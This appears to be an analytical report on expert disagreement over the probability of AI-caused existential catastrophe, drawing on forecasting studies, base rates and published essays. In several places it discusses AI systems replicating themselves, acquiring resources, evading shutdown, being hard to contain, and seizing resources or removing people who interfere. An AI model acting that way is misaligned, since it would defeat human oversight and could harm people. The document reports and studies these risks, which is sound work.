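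The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. For the pair with the median result, learning the answer would on average close about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7.

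Most of that narrowing would come from a "no", after which the concerned group's median estimate would fall slightly, from 25% to 22.8%. A "yes" would have a larger effect than the 5% suggests, but it adds little to the average because the sceptics thought it so unlikely. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, reducing the ratio between the two medians from 250 to 25. The concerned median would stay at 25%, because some concerned people thought that such a finding would prove that testing works or would prompt governments to act.

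Several much-discussed developments would not shift the median person's view in either group: faster American economic growth by 2030, compulsory testing of AI systems, and AI that writes academic reviews and popular apps on its own. The groups disagreed about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned participants put the probability between 15% and 75%, and the sceptics between 0.1% and 11.2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some of those who expected lower risk argued that an economy growing that fast would have to have its AI under control.

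Conditional estimates like these are unstable. In one scenario, AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After thinking for ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour on a similar version, the figure was 17%. Concerned participants also expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because governments had started to take notice.

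### Disagreements that remained

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Doubts about whether powerful AI will be built therefore can't explain why the two groups' estimates of catastrophic risk differ.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that shapes the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% among the concerned participants.

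The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which AI first causes one of these outcomes | Median, concerned | Median, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in those thousand years | 40% | 30% |

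The sceptics' medians for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because the middle answer for each period can come from a different person. At the start of the project, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 250 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by 2100, it was less than five times as high, and over a thousand years the two medians were nearly equal. A large part of the dispute is about how soon disaster might come and whether it would leave survivors.

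Disagreement about whether anyone would survive explains only part of the gap. The concerned participants' median estimate that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%. The groups also disagreed about what AI would be motivated to do. The concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to seize resources and remove people who might interfere. The sceptics replied that there are countless possible goals, that deception and violence have significant drawbacks, and that nobody had yet shown such drives in practice.

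The low estimates did not mean indifference. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote.

### Base rates and causal stories

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics argued that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been a disaster for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Both sides relied on base rates, meaning how often an event has happened in similar past cases, but they disagreed about which cases are similar.

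The sceptics and the concerned participants also built their estimates in opposite directions. One concerned participant said the sceptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while her own side listed everything that must go right for it to survive. Suppose a sceptic names four steps to extinction and gives each a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk of extinction is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If a concerned person names four conditions for survival and gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving. The risk is then 59%, about 73 times the sceptic's figure.

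Neither side has made an extreme claim about any single step. Their estimates differ because they treat different outcomes as the default, and either side can make its estimate more extreme by splitting a step in two. Different starting assumptions alone can therefore produce a gap as large as 66, but nobody has measured how much of the actual gap they cause.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down public debates between opposing experts into premises. It finds that disputes about existential risk concern causes and predictions, with little disagreement about which outcomes are desirable. In one debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that gradual development and countermeasures will keep AI's risks manageable. The other side argues that an existential risk offers no second chance. They disagree about whether past experience with countermeasures applies to a mistake that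 nobody can undo.

In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed on the typical harm to expect but differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophic outcome. The experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record from which to estimate a base rate.

Professions probably strengthen these habits. Field borrows the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who reason from problems in existing systems, and more philosophical thinkers, who think about the limits of very advanced ones. Superforecasters learn to begin with base rates because that works on questions that resolve within a year or two. People trained in AI safety learn to follow an argument to its conclusion because the danger has no precedent. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the sceptics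 in the collaboration met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and suggest that personality might play a part.

The best-known statement of the sceptics' outlook is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that inventions change the world only as fast as people and institutions can adopt them, which takes decades, and that people can keep control of AI with much the same tools they use for other hazardous technology. A reader who accepts this has reason to expect accidents and misuse, but also time to respond to them. The view fits Field's "tool" camp and the sceptics who expected AI to remain something like the internet.

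The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that adoption will be slow is stronger for economic change than for loss of control, because a system could cause great harm inside the company that built it before anyone else adopted it. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could give a much lower probability of catastrophe than someone who sees AI as a new kind of agent, but the essay doesn't measure how many experts hold that view.

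In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of American nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are less certain of it than people one step away, who rely on the results without seeing the problems behind them. He argued that committed opponents are also uncertain. O'Donovan and colleagues apply this idea to AI researchers when they object to asking for a single percentage.

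For a yes-or-no event, less certainty means a probability further from 0% and 100%. MacKenzie's claim therefore fits the XPT, whose AI specialists gave higher estimates than its superforecasters, and it could account for part of the eightfold difference between the two groups. It fits the summit less well. The summit's attendees are close to the debate about risk, but many of them don't build AI systems, and Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. The claim also doesn't predict whether an insider's doubts will raise or lower an estimate that starts in the middle, so it can't explain much of the gap between the specialists' 3% and the summit's 25%.

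### Whether the groups have moved closer

Since 2025, superforecasters and experts have drawn closer on near-term questions. In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI's gold-level results in July 2025 forced both groups to revise their forecasts in the same direction. By mid-2026, the LEAP superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

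Agreement of this kind has little bearing on estimates of extinction risk, because the participants in the 2023 collaboration said in advance that most such developments would hardly change their views. For example, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned participants gave it 10%. AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics. The participants had said that if AI did solve novel problems, the median sceptic would put the risk of extinction at 0.12% and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%.

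Evidence about control should matter more to these experts. In November 2026, Axios published staff accounts of models that are hard to contain in internal tests. These accounts concern the same danger as the METR question but don't meet its conditions. On 12 June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which supports the sceptics' expectation that governments will react to danger. Three concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 for that kind of reason.

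Nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants the original question again, so the closest substitute is to compare different people. The concerned group started at a median of 25% in April 2023. The summit's attendees gave 25% in February 2026, under a broader definition that should have produced a higher number. Comparable people may therefore have become a little less worried, but 11 hand-picked participants and 59 attendees of an invitation-only meeting are too few, and too different, to show it.
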